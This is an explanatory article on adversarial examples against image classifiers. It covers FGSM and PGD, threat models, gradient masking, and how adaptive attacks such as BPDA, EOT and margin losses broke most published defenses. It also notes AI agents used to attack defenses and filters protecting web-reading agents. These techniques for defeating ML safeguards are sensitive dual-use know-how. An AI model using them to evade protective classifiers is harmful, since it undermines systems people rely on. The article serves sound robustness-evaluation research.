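# Have more robust convolutional networks fixed security problems, and how should such claims be tested?

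## What would it mean for a more robust network to fix a security problem?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model used mainly to recognise what an image shows. Its input is a grid of numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colours. The first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values and adds up the products. Because the same filter is used across the whole image, a 5×5 filter needs only 25 weights per colour, whatever the image's size. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, with simple nonlinear steps in between. The last layer produces a score for each class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score. Training uses a loss, a number that grows as the answers get worse. A program computes how the loss would change if each weight changed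 slightly (the gradient), then adjusts all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Anyone with a copy of the network can do the same calculation for the pixels to find which way to change each one to raise the loss, and most attacks on image classifiers start from that calculation.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would still judge it correctly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) notes that the altered image can look identical to the original to the human eye. Researchers have proposed many defenses, which are changes to the model, its training or its input processing meant to make adversarial examples harder to find. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) selected 211 papers that propose clearly different defenses and publish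 code. Defense papers typically report that a network has become more robust, but whether that fixes a security problem depends on who is attacking and what they can do.

### How small changes add up

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked classifiers that separate malicious PDF files from harmless ones by counting keywords in the file's structure. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but can hardly remove any without corrupting it. By following the gradient, they got malicious files past a linear classifier almost every time with only five to ten added keywords. An attacker without access to the classifier did nearly as well by training a copy on 100 sample files.

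The same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the effect in deep networks for images and coined the name "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify a correctly classified image as a class they had chosen. They made AlexNet, a convolutional network for photographs, label every picture in a randomly chosen set "ostrich", using changes a viewer could barely see. Many of the altered inputs also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different data.

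Why should changes this small matter at all? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that fits into a few lines of arithmetic. Take a classifier much simpler than a convolutional network: it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. A 32×32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs. Suppose that each input runs from 0 to 1, that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that the attacker may change each input by at most 8/255, about 3% of the range. The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. Each change pushes the total the same way, by 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003. Together they push it by

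3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

A dog picture whose total was −0.5 now has a total of +0.46, so the classifier labels it "cat", though no single input has changed visibly. If the attacker kept the changes the same size but chose the direction of each by coin toss, most of them would cancel and the total would typically move by about 0.017, some 55 times less.

In general, the best change for the attacker is η = ε · sign(w), where w is the list of weights and ε is the largest change allowed per input. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) gives the rule in this form and describes the linear explanation as the generally accepted one at that time. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the total moves by εmn. Since n grows with the size of the image while ε stays fixed, the attacker can move the total further in bigger images.

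A convolutional network is not linear, but an attacker can treat it as if it were in the close neighbourhood of one image, with the gradient standing in for the weights. That is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss; ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attack costs one gradient computation. Against a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, Goodfellow and colleagues measured an error rate of 87.15% with ε = 0.1. (They had rescaled the pixel values beforehand, so this ε does not compare directly with 8/255.)

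The arithmetic shows how tiny changes can accumulate, but it is less well supported as an explanation of how deep networks behave. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that an image and its FGSM version lie on the same linear piece of the network's function, and found that they did not. The path between them was also more nonlinear than a path in a random direction. FGSM still works, but why it does is an open question.

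### Threat models

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and what resources the attacker has. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defense, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, as it would be if the attacker could replace the whole picture.

An attacker may be satisfied with any wrong answer or may need a particular one. Malware authors, for instance, only want malicious files to be classified as harmless.

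A perturbation budget ε usually defines what the attacker may change. It is the largest permitted change, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞, as in the worked example. A claim of robustness in one norm does not cover other norms. Carlini and colleagues likewise say that an attack outside the stated budget may teach something useful but does not break the defense.

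A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on one model and uses them on another, which works because different networks tend to fail on the same inputs. Security engineers have long assumed that the enemy knows how a system works and lacks only a replaceable secret such as a key (Kerckhoffs' principle). Carlini and colleagues apply the same assumption to defenses.

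In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the particular defense as well as the weights, and designs the attack to defeat it. The procedure in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) was to read the paper describing the defense for reasons it might still fail, write a new loss function on which gradient descent could succeed, choose a way to minimise it, and repeat these steps using what was learnt from the last attempt. Off-the-shelf attacks with default settings are a poor substitute, since their inventors tuned them against older defenses.

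### Projected gradient descent

FGSM takes one large step in a direction that is right only close to the starting image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the direction each time. For an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget ε around the original image x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point.
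3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any value is now more than ε from its original, set it back to the limit (the projection), and keep all values within the range of a valid image.
5. Return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete, then check whether the network's answer is wrong. Restart from another random point if time allows.

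As a formula, with Π for the projection and t for the step number:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard tool both for attacking networks and for adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. On CIFAR-10 they trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. Seven steps of 2 could change a pixel value by 14, so the projection is needed to keep the change within 8.

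They also argued that PGD might be enough. For each of a handful of images, they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points, and the final losses were close together with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but conceded that their search could have missed rare points with much higher loss.

### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

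Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack. A defender would like to know a stricter quantity, the share it classifies correctly under *every* permitted alteration.

Nobody can measure that by trying every permitted version of an image. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, which makes about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions. An attack tries a few dozen or a few thousand of them. If one makes the network fail, the network is not robust on that image. If none does, a better attack may still succeed. The measured figure can therefore be too high, because some images survive only when the attack is poor. It can't be too low, because a truly robust image survives every attack, provided that the tester keeps to the budget and counts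 correctly.

The results that Mądry and colleagues reported for a single adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 show how much room this leaves.

| Attack | Built on | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | a copy trained on unaltered images | 85.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM | the network itself | 56.1% |
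| PGD, 7 steps | the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | the network itself | 45.8% |

Every row uses the same network and the same perturbation budget. If the team had tested only FGSM, they would have reported 56.1% accuracy, about ten points higher than the 45.8% they measured with 20 steps of PGD. A stronger attack might lower the figure further.

Biggio and colleagues had found a starker case in their PDF experiments. Neural networks at first looked far more robust than the other classifiers because their output barely changed over large regions. The gradient there was close to zero, so the attack stalled after a few steps. When the team added a term that pulled the malicious files towards regions full of harmless ones, the attack progressed again and many more files evaded detection, which showed that the networks had been just as weak as the other classifiers. Later researchers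 gave the name gradient masking to properties that make gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. They ask researchers who have just built a defense to try as hard as they can to break it.

### Average inputs and chosen inputs

Ordinary accuracy is an average over images that nobody chose maliciously. A system that fails on one input in a billion is excellent by that measure, and testers would have trouble noticing the fault because a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding it. An attacker searches for a failing input instead of sampling at random, and can use it repeatedly once it is found.

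Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with changes chosen to fool the network, using handwritten digits. The network still classified 51% of the digits correctly under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but chosen changes roughly sixteen times smaller reduced its accuracy to 0%. Testing with noise, blur or bad weather is useful for other reasons, but it gives little idea of what an attacker who can compute the network's gradient can do.

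Robust accuracy is still an average over test images, though not over alterations, and it is easy to misread as the probability that a network is safe. If an attacker can choose from five unrelated images and needs only one to work, the chance that the network with 45.8% robust accuracy withstands all five attacks is 0.458⁵, or about 2%.

### Three claims that sound alike

When people say that a more robust network improves security, they may mean that a benchmark score rose, that no attacker within a stated threat model succeeds, or that a deployed system is safer, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

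The benchmark claim is the easiest to check. An independent researcher runs the same attack, with the same budget and test images, on the old and new networks and compares their robust and clean accuracy. This requires the release of the trained networks, not just a description of them. Higher robust accuracy shows only that one attack, or a fixed set of attacks such as the standard suite AutoAttack, succeeded less often. A design that merely hampers the attacks used in the test will also raise the score.

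The threat-model claim covers every attack within the stated limits, including attacks not yet invented. For real networks, the claim has to be partial, for example that no attacker with a budget of 8/255 can push accuracy on a given test set below 60%. One attack that lowers accuracy to 55% refutes it. A mathematical proof can establish the claim for particular images and a particular budget. Without a proof, the best available support is a record of failed adaptive attacks, and the strength of that support depends on the skill and effort behind them. Failed attacks by people who wanted to break the defense are stronger evidence than a few failed runs by its own inventors.

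Neither of these settles the deployment claim. Norm budgets are popular because researchers can define and measure them exactly, but real attackers have no reason to stay within them. Someone who writes a malicious PDF needs the file to keep working and does not care whether the change is small. Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness within a norm budget does not imply robustness in more realistic settings, but they say a network that lacks the first almost certainly lacks the second. That second inference looks too quick, at least for white-box results, because an attacker who can only hold a printed sign up to a camera, with no view of the network behind it, has less knowledge and control than those results assume.

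Verifying the deployment claim means testing the whole system, from sensor or upload form to final decision, against what its actual attackers want and have the resources to do. Carlini and colleagues remark that altered road signs, the standard example in this literature, may interest few real adversaries because there is little money to be made from confusing a self-driving car. The results should show how often attackers succeed and what resources they need, before and after the change. They should also include any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs, because even a small loss may not be worth accepting where attacks are rare and the resulting errors do little harm.

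## Have published defenses survived independent attack?

Most published defenses have not survived independent attack. Between 2016 and 2022, five rounds of independent attack covered 42 of them. For 40, the attackers pushed accuracy below what the inventors had reported, in many cases leaving no measurable robustness. The two that kept their claimed accuracy were both forms of adversarial training.

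### Early claims, 2015 to 2017

In 2016, defensive distillation looked like one of the few strong defenses. A developer trains a network normally and records the probability it gives each class for every training image, smoothed by a constant called the temperature. The developer then trains a second network of the same design on these smoothed probabilities instead of the plain labels. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reported that this cut an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on one network and from 87.89% to 5.11% on another. The paper also reported that gradients had shrunk by factors of up to 10³⁰, which it presented as a sign of lower sensitivity but which in hindsight was a warning sign of gradient masking.

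Two papers in July 2016 reached opposite conclusions about defensive distillation because only one adapted its attack to the defense. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) ran FGSM against networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The attack succeeded 88.03% of the time on an ordinary network and less than 1.5% of the time on one distilled at a temperature of 100. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made three small changes to a standard attack. Their version caused 96.4% of MNIST images to be misclassified as a class they had chosen, while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average.

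A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three new attacks, one for each of the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, that succeeded on every image tried, with or without distillation. The 100% success rate proves little by itself, because these attacks look for the smallest change that works, and any attack with no limit on the change should eventually succeed. A useful defense would force the attacker to make much larger changes, and Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation brought little security benefit.

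Other researchers were meanwhile trying to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested the ten detection methods proposed in the first seven papers on this approach. Six were much less effective than their inventors believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was there. When the attacker had full knowledge of each detector, five of the ten methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

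One of the detectors treats "adversarial" as an eleventh class alongside the ten digits. It caught 98.5% of the examples made by an attacker who was unaware of it. An attacker who knew about it always succeeded, and the average ℓ2 size of the change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26, about 10%. A similar detector did no better. On CIFAR-10, where robustness had not been claimed for either detector, catching 70% of adversarial examples also meant rejecting 40% of unmodified images.

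### Conference defenses, 2018 to 2022

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied all nine papers that claimed white-box robustness without a proof and were accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking caused by a defense's design. They circumvented six of the seven completely and the seventh partially.

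Reported counts of the defenses this study broke vary. The count is seven of nine in its own conclusion, while Carlini and colleagues credit it with eight in the AutoAdvExBench paper. The detailed count, which is the one to use, is six defenses fully broken, one partly broken and two not broken.

The attack reduced the accuracy of two defenses to 0%. One, which rebuilds each image from patches of clean images, had kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The other, which randomly resizes and pads each image, had kept 32.8%. PixelDefend, which makes each image more probable under a generative model before classifying it, fell from 46% to 9% on CIFAR-10.

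Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce, partly survived attack, keeping 55% accuracy on MNIST. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images the generator can produce, and a perfect version of the defense would have left those unchanged. The real version searches imprecisely for the closest image, which altered the examples enough to make the attack fail. Its remaining robustness may therefore come more from the imprecise search than from the idea behind the defense.

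The two papers that held up made very different claims. The team could only reduce the CIFAR-10 accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network to 47%, which was consistent with the original paper. The paper on a variant called cascade adversarial training had claimed only 16% accuracy at about half the usual perturbation budget, and the team measured 15%. Mądry's method keeps over 70% at that budget. Surviving an independent attack shows that the inventors measured accuracy properly, even if the defense is weak.

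Careless testing alone probably doesn't explain these failures, since they continued after testing improved. In 2017 hardly any defense paper tried an adaptive attack, but by 2020 nearly all did. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examined thirteen of these later defenses, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and found every one less robust than claimed. The team contacted the inventors of all thirteen before publication. The inventors of twelve confirmed that the evaluations were accurate, and those of the other did not reply.

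Independent attacks cut the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a group of networks designed to correct each other's errors from 57% to under 5% at the usual perturbation budget. A statistical detector that had caught 71.4% of adversarial examples caught none. Accuracy with the k-winners-take-all activation function, designed to make gradients useless to attackers, fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. Another defense was reported to have over 75% accuracy on MNIST when the attacker could change 55 pixels, although earlier work had shown that changing 25 is enough to make people read a different digit. The new attack changed a median of 14.8 pixels, about as many as it takes to fool an undefended network.

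The team had expected one of the thirteen defenses to resist attack. It uses adversarially trained detectors, one per class, in two different arrangements, and its inventors had evaluated it sensibly. Robust accuracy still dropped from 30% to 11% in one arrangement and from 55% to 37% in the other. Doubling the number of attack steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point, so the team thought the true robust accuracy was probably not much lower.

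Developers then turned to defenses that clean each image as it arrives or adjust the network for it. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust classifiers, excludes these defenses because its standard attacks may not work properly on them. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) tested nine of them and found that all nine papers had overestimated robust accuracy, by amounts ranging from under 5 percentage points to more than 50. None of the defenses significantly improved on an ordinary fixed network, and they took between 2 and 518 times as long to classify an image.

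### Two cases from 2024

Sabre, a defense by Diallo and Patras, appeared at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. It filters noise out of an image and reconstructs it before classifying it. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, saw signs of gradient masking in the published results and traced them to a bug in the evaluation code. After he corrected one line, Sabre's robust accuracy was 0%.

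Sabre's inventors responded with a modified version that included a component their paper had not described. Carlini found a second bug in it, changed one more line, and lowered robust accuracy below the baseline's. They modified the defense again, and he brought robust accuracy back to 0% by disabling one line during the attack. Reviewers at a security conference had accepted the original results, and a table of accuracies would not have shown them the faulty line.

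The defense in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, is a more interesting failure because the early evidence for it was stronger. It feeds a convolutional network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, then combines predictions from the network's intermediate layers. It had resisted several strong attacks. The changes that attackers made to images also looked to people like the target class, a property that researchers associate with robust networks.

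Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, found that the defense's random noise and its method of combining predictions masked the gradient. Using standard adaptive attack techniques and a perturbation budget of 8/255, they reduced robust accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

More recent work adds little to this list. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues had AI agents attack 51 implementations of defenses for AutoAdvExBench, but they warn that a successful attack there does not definitively break a defense, because they may have simplified some defenses or chosen poor settings. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) still call the robustness of vision systems "largely unsolved", but their evidence comes from attacks on commercial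 products, not on a published defense.

The table gives one example from each evaluation, with the result before and after an attack tailored to the defense.

| Evaluation | Defenses attacked | Example: before | Example: after | Outcome for the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2016 | Defensive distillation | 0.45% of attacks succeed | 100% succeed | Little security benefit |
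| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 detectors | Extra "adversarial" class: 98.5% detected | All attacks succeed, with changes about 10% larger | All evaded; 5 added no robustness |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 from ICLR | PixelDefend: 46% robust accuracy | 9% | 6 fully broken, 1 partly, 2 held |
| *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020 | 13 from three conferences | Error-correcting networks: 57% | Under 5% | All 13 weaker than claimed |
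| Croce and colleagues, 2022 | 9 that adapt at test time | Purification with a generative model: 69.7% | 33.7% | All 9 weaker than claimed |
| Carlini, 2024 | Sabre | Reported as robust | 0% | Broken, and again after each of two revisions |
| Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr, 2024 | Ensemble everything everywhere | 62% | 4% | Broken |

### Where the remaining accuracy came from

Several of these "broken" defenses kept a respectable accuracy under attack, but a defense deserves credit only for the accuracy it adds to the underlying network. Croce and colleagues measured accuracy with and without the defense. One of the nine defenses they tested had reported 79.2% robust accuracy but had 66.6% in their tests, the same as the underlying network alone. Four others made an already robust network less robust. The largest drop among those four was from 49.3% to 43.8%, and that defense also made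 classification take 40 times as long.

The earlier studies show the same pattern. Mixup inference, which blends each input with other images before classifying it, appeared to raise a network's robust accuracy from 42.5% to about 57%, but a proper attack reduced it to 43.9%. Thermometer encoding, which rewrites pixel values as strings of ones and zeros, was reported to reach 80% when combined with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves alone. In all these cases, the remaining robustness came from adversarial training, and the new component added almost nothing or made the network less robust.

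There are exceptions. The purification method in the table started from a network with no robustness and still had 33.7% accuracy after the attack, though it took 176 times as long to run. A network trained on the output of ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, was moderately robust even without the reconstruction step, and the attackers could not get its accuracy below 10%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* explicitly declines to dismiss the ideas behind the defenses it attacked. Some of these ideas may help a little, but the original papers did not show by how much.

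### How the evaluators chose their targets

Forty of the 42 defenses failed, or about 95%, but this is not a reliable estimate of the failure rate for defenses in general because the 42 were not a random sample.

The ICLR study comes closest to giving a real failure rate, since the team took every paper that met its criteria. Its result of seven of nine covers one conference in one year and leaves out defenses with proofs. The 2017 study of detectors was also not very selective, as it took the earliest papers. The 2020 evaluators looked for defenses that each illustrated a different idea and dropped any that they expected to fail for the same reason as another, but they reported every defense they had selected, whatever the result. Croce and colleagues concentrated on a type of defense that standard attacks handle badly, which is where one would expect inflated claims.

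Published attacks also give an incomplete record of which defenses fail and which survive. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers do not usually count breaking one defense as a contribution, so attack papers tend to cover many defenses that fail in some new way. Failures for familiar reasons may go unpublished, and so may unsuccessful attacks on good defenses. The first omission lowers the apparent failure rate and the second raises it, but there is no way to tell which effect is larger.

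The group of attackers is also small, and Carlini took part in six of the seven evaluations in the table. This matters less for the validity of the breaks, because anyone with the network and the altered images can check that the changes stay within the budget and that the answers are wrong. But it limits how many defenses get examined, and few have been so far.

Carlini and colleagues count over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis has shown to be ineffective. They searched ten years of papers and found 1,652 that might concern defenses, then narrowed these to the 211 mentioned earlier. The 42 defenses attacked by hand are a fifth of the 211 and under 3% of the 1,652. The 1,652 include some papers that propose no defense, and the 211 leave out many that do, but by either count outsiders have not closely attacked most published defenses.

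If one of those untested defenses has no proof and is claimed to do much better than adversarial training, the sensible starting assumption for a developer is that the claim is too high. Defenses that looked just as good have failed repeatedly, including ones whose inventors had tried to break them. These failures don't show how likely any particular defense is to fail.

Testing the rest would be hard because much of the code is difficult to run. Carlini and colleagues tried to run the code for all 211 papers and, after a few hours' work on each, could reproduce only 46, or 22%. Most failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions for installing the code and training the network. The researchers stress that this does not make the papers wrong. But an outsider who wants to attack one of the other 165 defenses may first have to rebuild it, and its inventors can then object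 that the rebuilt version is not theirs. All thirteen defenses in the 2020 study had code that was public or available on request.

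## Why do first tests miss attacks that later succeed?

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* broke thirteen defenses using only techniques that were already well known. The defenses' inventors had tested them too, but they had often reused successful attacks on earlier defenses without adapting them to the new ones.

An attack searches for adversarial examples, usually by following a gradient, and it can fail even when many exist. The best-known reason is gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues divided it into shattered gradients, which do not exist or are numerically wrong; stochastic gradients, which change at random between runs; and vanishing or exploding gradients, which are too small or too large to use. An attack can also fail because it maximises the wrong quantity, stops too early, contains a bug or leaves out part of the defense.

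### Steps that have no gradient

Suppose a defender adds a layer g that rounds every input value to the nearest tenth, hoping to wipe out small changes before they reach the network. A pixel value of 0.53 comes out as 0.5, and so does 0.52 or 0.54. The output is flat there, so its slope is zero. At a border such as 0.55 the output jumps and has no slope at all. To find how the loss depends on a pixel, a program multiplies the slopes of all the layers in between, and a single zero makes the whole product zero:

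∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂g · ∂g/∂x = ∂L/∂g · 0 = 0

PGD moves each pixel in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. When the gradient is zero, PGD never leaves its starting point, and the tester sees the attack fail on almost every image.

Athalye and colleagues' remedy is the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker still runs the image forward through the real rounding layer. Only in the gradient calculation does the attacker replace g with a smooth function h that behaves roughly like it:

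∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ Jₕ(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y), with u = g(x)

Here f is the part of the network after the layer, and Jₕ is the matrix of slopes of h. For rounding, the obvious choice is h(x) = x, because a rounded value is close to the original. This function has slope 1, so the attacker computes the gradient at the rounded image and uses it unchanged for the unrounded one.

If this borrowed gradient points upwards for the pixel at 0.53, PGD moves the pixel in steps of 2/255, first to 0.538 and then to 0.546. Both values still round to 0.5, so the network's input doesn't change. The third step takes the pixel to 0.554, which rounds to 0.6. The network now receives a change of 0.1, over three times the budget of 8/255. A pixel at 0.50 can't reach a rounding border within the budget, so the value the network receives for it stays the same.

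These two effects cancel out. The linear classifier described earlier had 3,072 weights of ±0.01, and an attacker could move its total by 0.96. If pixel values are evenly spread, about 31.4% of them lie close enough to a border to cross it in the direction the attacker wants. Each crossing moves the total by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, which gives

3,072 × 0.314 × 0.001 ≈ 0.96.

The rounding layer has removed the gradient completely, and on average the classifier is as easy to fool as before.

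A similar case near the top of RobustBench is MeanSparse, a method that flattens small variations in a network's internal values. Adding it to the top-ranked network, which has 73.71% robust accuracy, seemed to raise that figure to 75.28% under AutoAttack. With BPDA, the figure is 73.10%, slightly worse than without MeanSparse. On a second network, an apparent gain of one point became a loss of two with BPDA.

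How well BPDA works depends on how closely its stand-in matches the filter. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how different input filters change clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression leave an image nearly unchanged, so h(x) = x works well for them. Filters based on generative models alter even a clean image substantially, so the stand-in's gradient no longer matches what the filter does. A failed BPDA attack on such a filter is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

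### Random defenses

Some defenses resize the image at random or add noise to it. The gradient for one random draw may be wrong for the next, so the search wanders. Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the single gradient with an average over K draws:

∇ₓ E[L(f(T(x)), y)] ≈ (1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓ L(f(Tₖ(x)), y)

Tₖ is the random transformation in draw k. Averaging over K draws shrinks the noise by a factor of √K. Suppose the true average slope for one pixel is +1 and the noise in a single draw has a standard deviation of 5. One draw then gives the right sign 58% of the time, an average of 20 draws 81% of the time, and an average of 100 draws 98% of the time. Each step of the attack requires K gradient computations, so testers are tempted to use too few draws.

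### Losses that vanish or mislead

Defensive distillation made the attacker's gradients vanish. Most classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the raw class scores (the logits) into probabilities p. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where y is the correct class, and its slope with respect to the score of a wrong class i is pᵢ. If the correct class leads by 10, that slope is about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.00005, which is small but usable. Distillation at a temperature of 100 makes the scores roughly 100 times larger, so the lead becomes 1,000 and the slope falls to about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

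An attacker can avoid the problem by skipping the softmax and maximising the margin between the scores themselves:

L(x) = max_{i≠y} zᵢ − z_y

The loss has a slope of +1 with respect to the strongest wrong class's score and −1 with respect to the correct class's score, however large the scores are. Carlini and Wagner used losses of this kind in their successful attacks on defensive distillation.

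Cross-entropy has another fault that a better optimiser can't fix. Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. The network assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 to one altered image, and 0.45, 0.54 and 0.01 to another. The loss is 0.92 for the first image and 0.80 for the second, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first. But only the second image fools the network. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* calls such a loss inconsistent, because even a perfect search for its maximum may end at an image that the network classifies correctly. The margin loss is consistent because it is positive exactly when the network's answer is wrong.

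An attack may also need a loss function designed for the defense it targets. One of the thirteen defenses trained a network to place its outputs near fixed points, one for each class, and chose the class whose point was nearest. Its inventors had attacked it using softmax cross-entropy, which has little to do with that rule. The later attack used the distances to the points directly and cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to under 0.5%.

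Another of the thirteen detected adversarial examples by adding noise to the input and checking how much the class scores moved. Standard attacks produced images that were either more or less sensitive to noise than clean ones, so the detector caught them. The later attackers picked a clean image x* from another class and minimised

‖z(x′) − z(x*)‖²

so that the altered image x′ had the scores of an ordinary picture. This reduced accuracy to 17%, and adding EOT reduced it to 0%.

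### Searches that stop early, and faulty code

A first test may miss an attack because the search was too short. If each random restart has a 5% chance of finding an adversarial example for a given image, a single run misses it 95% of the time, 30 restarts miss it 21% of the time, and 100 miss it 0.6% of the time. Running the attack for longer shows whether accuracy would keep falling. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports such a test for filters that protect AI agents reading web pages. Extending the attack to 180 steps and adding a restart of a second attack lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points for one filter and by 15 for another. The test covered only 20 pages, so the second figure could be anywhere from 2.5 to 30, but the shorter attack had clearly stopped too early on that filter.

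Bugs can make a defense look strong, as the faulty line in Sabre's evaluation code did. Standard tools have them too: Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, reported a bug in AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses that affected results by up to 10 percentage points. A tester can catch many gradient bugs by comparing the program's gradient with a direct measurement. For a small number h and any direction v,

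[L(x + hv) − L(x − hv)] / 2h ≈ ∇ₓL · v

should hold wherever the loss is smooth. If the two sides disagree, either the code is wrong or the defense contains a step like the rounding layer.

### Building the attack around the defense

The weakest kind of test attacks the bare classifier and then passes the resulting images through the defense. A paper may include such a test as a baseline, but it measures robustness only against attackers who do not know about the defense. One of the thirteen defenses compressed each image by keeping only its largest frequency components, and its paper had no adaptive test. The later attackers broke this defense by rewriting the compression step so that it had a gradient and then running an ordinary attack through the whole system.

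Their general advice is to include every part of the defense that has a usable gradient, start with plain gradient descent, and add complexity only when that fails, because it is easier to see why a simple attack has failed. Sometimes simplifying the attack means leaving out parts of the defense. One defense combined several generative models, four loss terms and a final check that rejected unusual inputs. Its inventors attacked all of these parts at once and found few adversarial examples, even with large changes to the images. The later team noticed that only one of the four terms had much influence on the class scores. They attacked that term, imitated the scores of clean images to get past the final check, and reduced accuracy to 1%.

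An attack that ignores the defense is still useful as a cross-check. SODEF, a defense listed on RobustBench, adds a block designed to keep a network's output stable. Under AutoAttack, the defended network had 71.28% robust accuracy, compared with 66.56% for the underlying network. But adversarial examples made on the underlying network reduced the defended network's robust accuracy to 64.20%. An attack that uses full knowledge of the defense should do at least as well as one that reuses examples from another model. When it does worse, its gradients are probably poor.

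Some defenses leave no gradient worth repairing. The attacker can then estimate the gradient by trying many nearby inputs, or make random changes and keep any that raise the loss. Both methods need only the network's outputs, so people usually class them as black-box attacks, but they are just as useful to an attacker who has the weights.

### k-winners-take-all

The k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) defense is designed to hide its gradients. Each layer of a convolutional network passes its results through an activation function, which usually sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. k-WTA instead keeps the k largest values in the layer and sets the others to zero.

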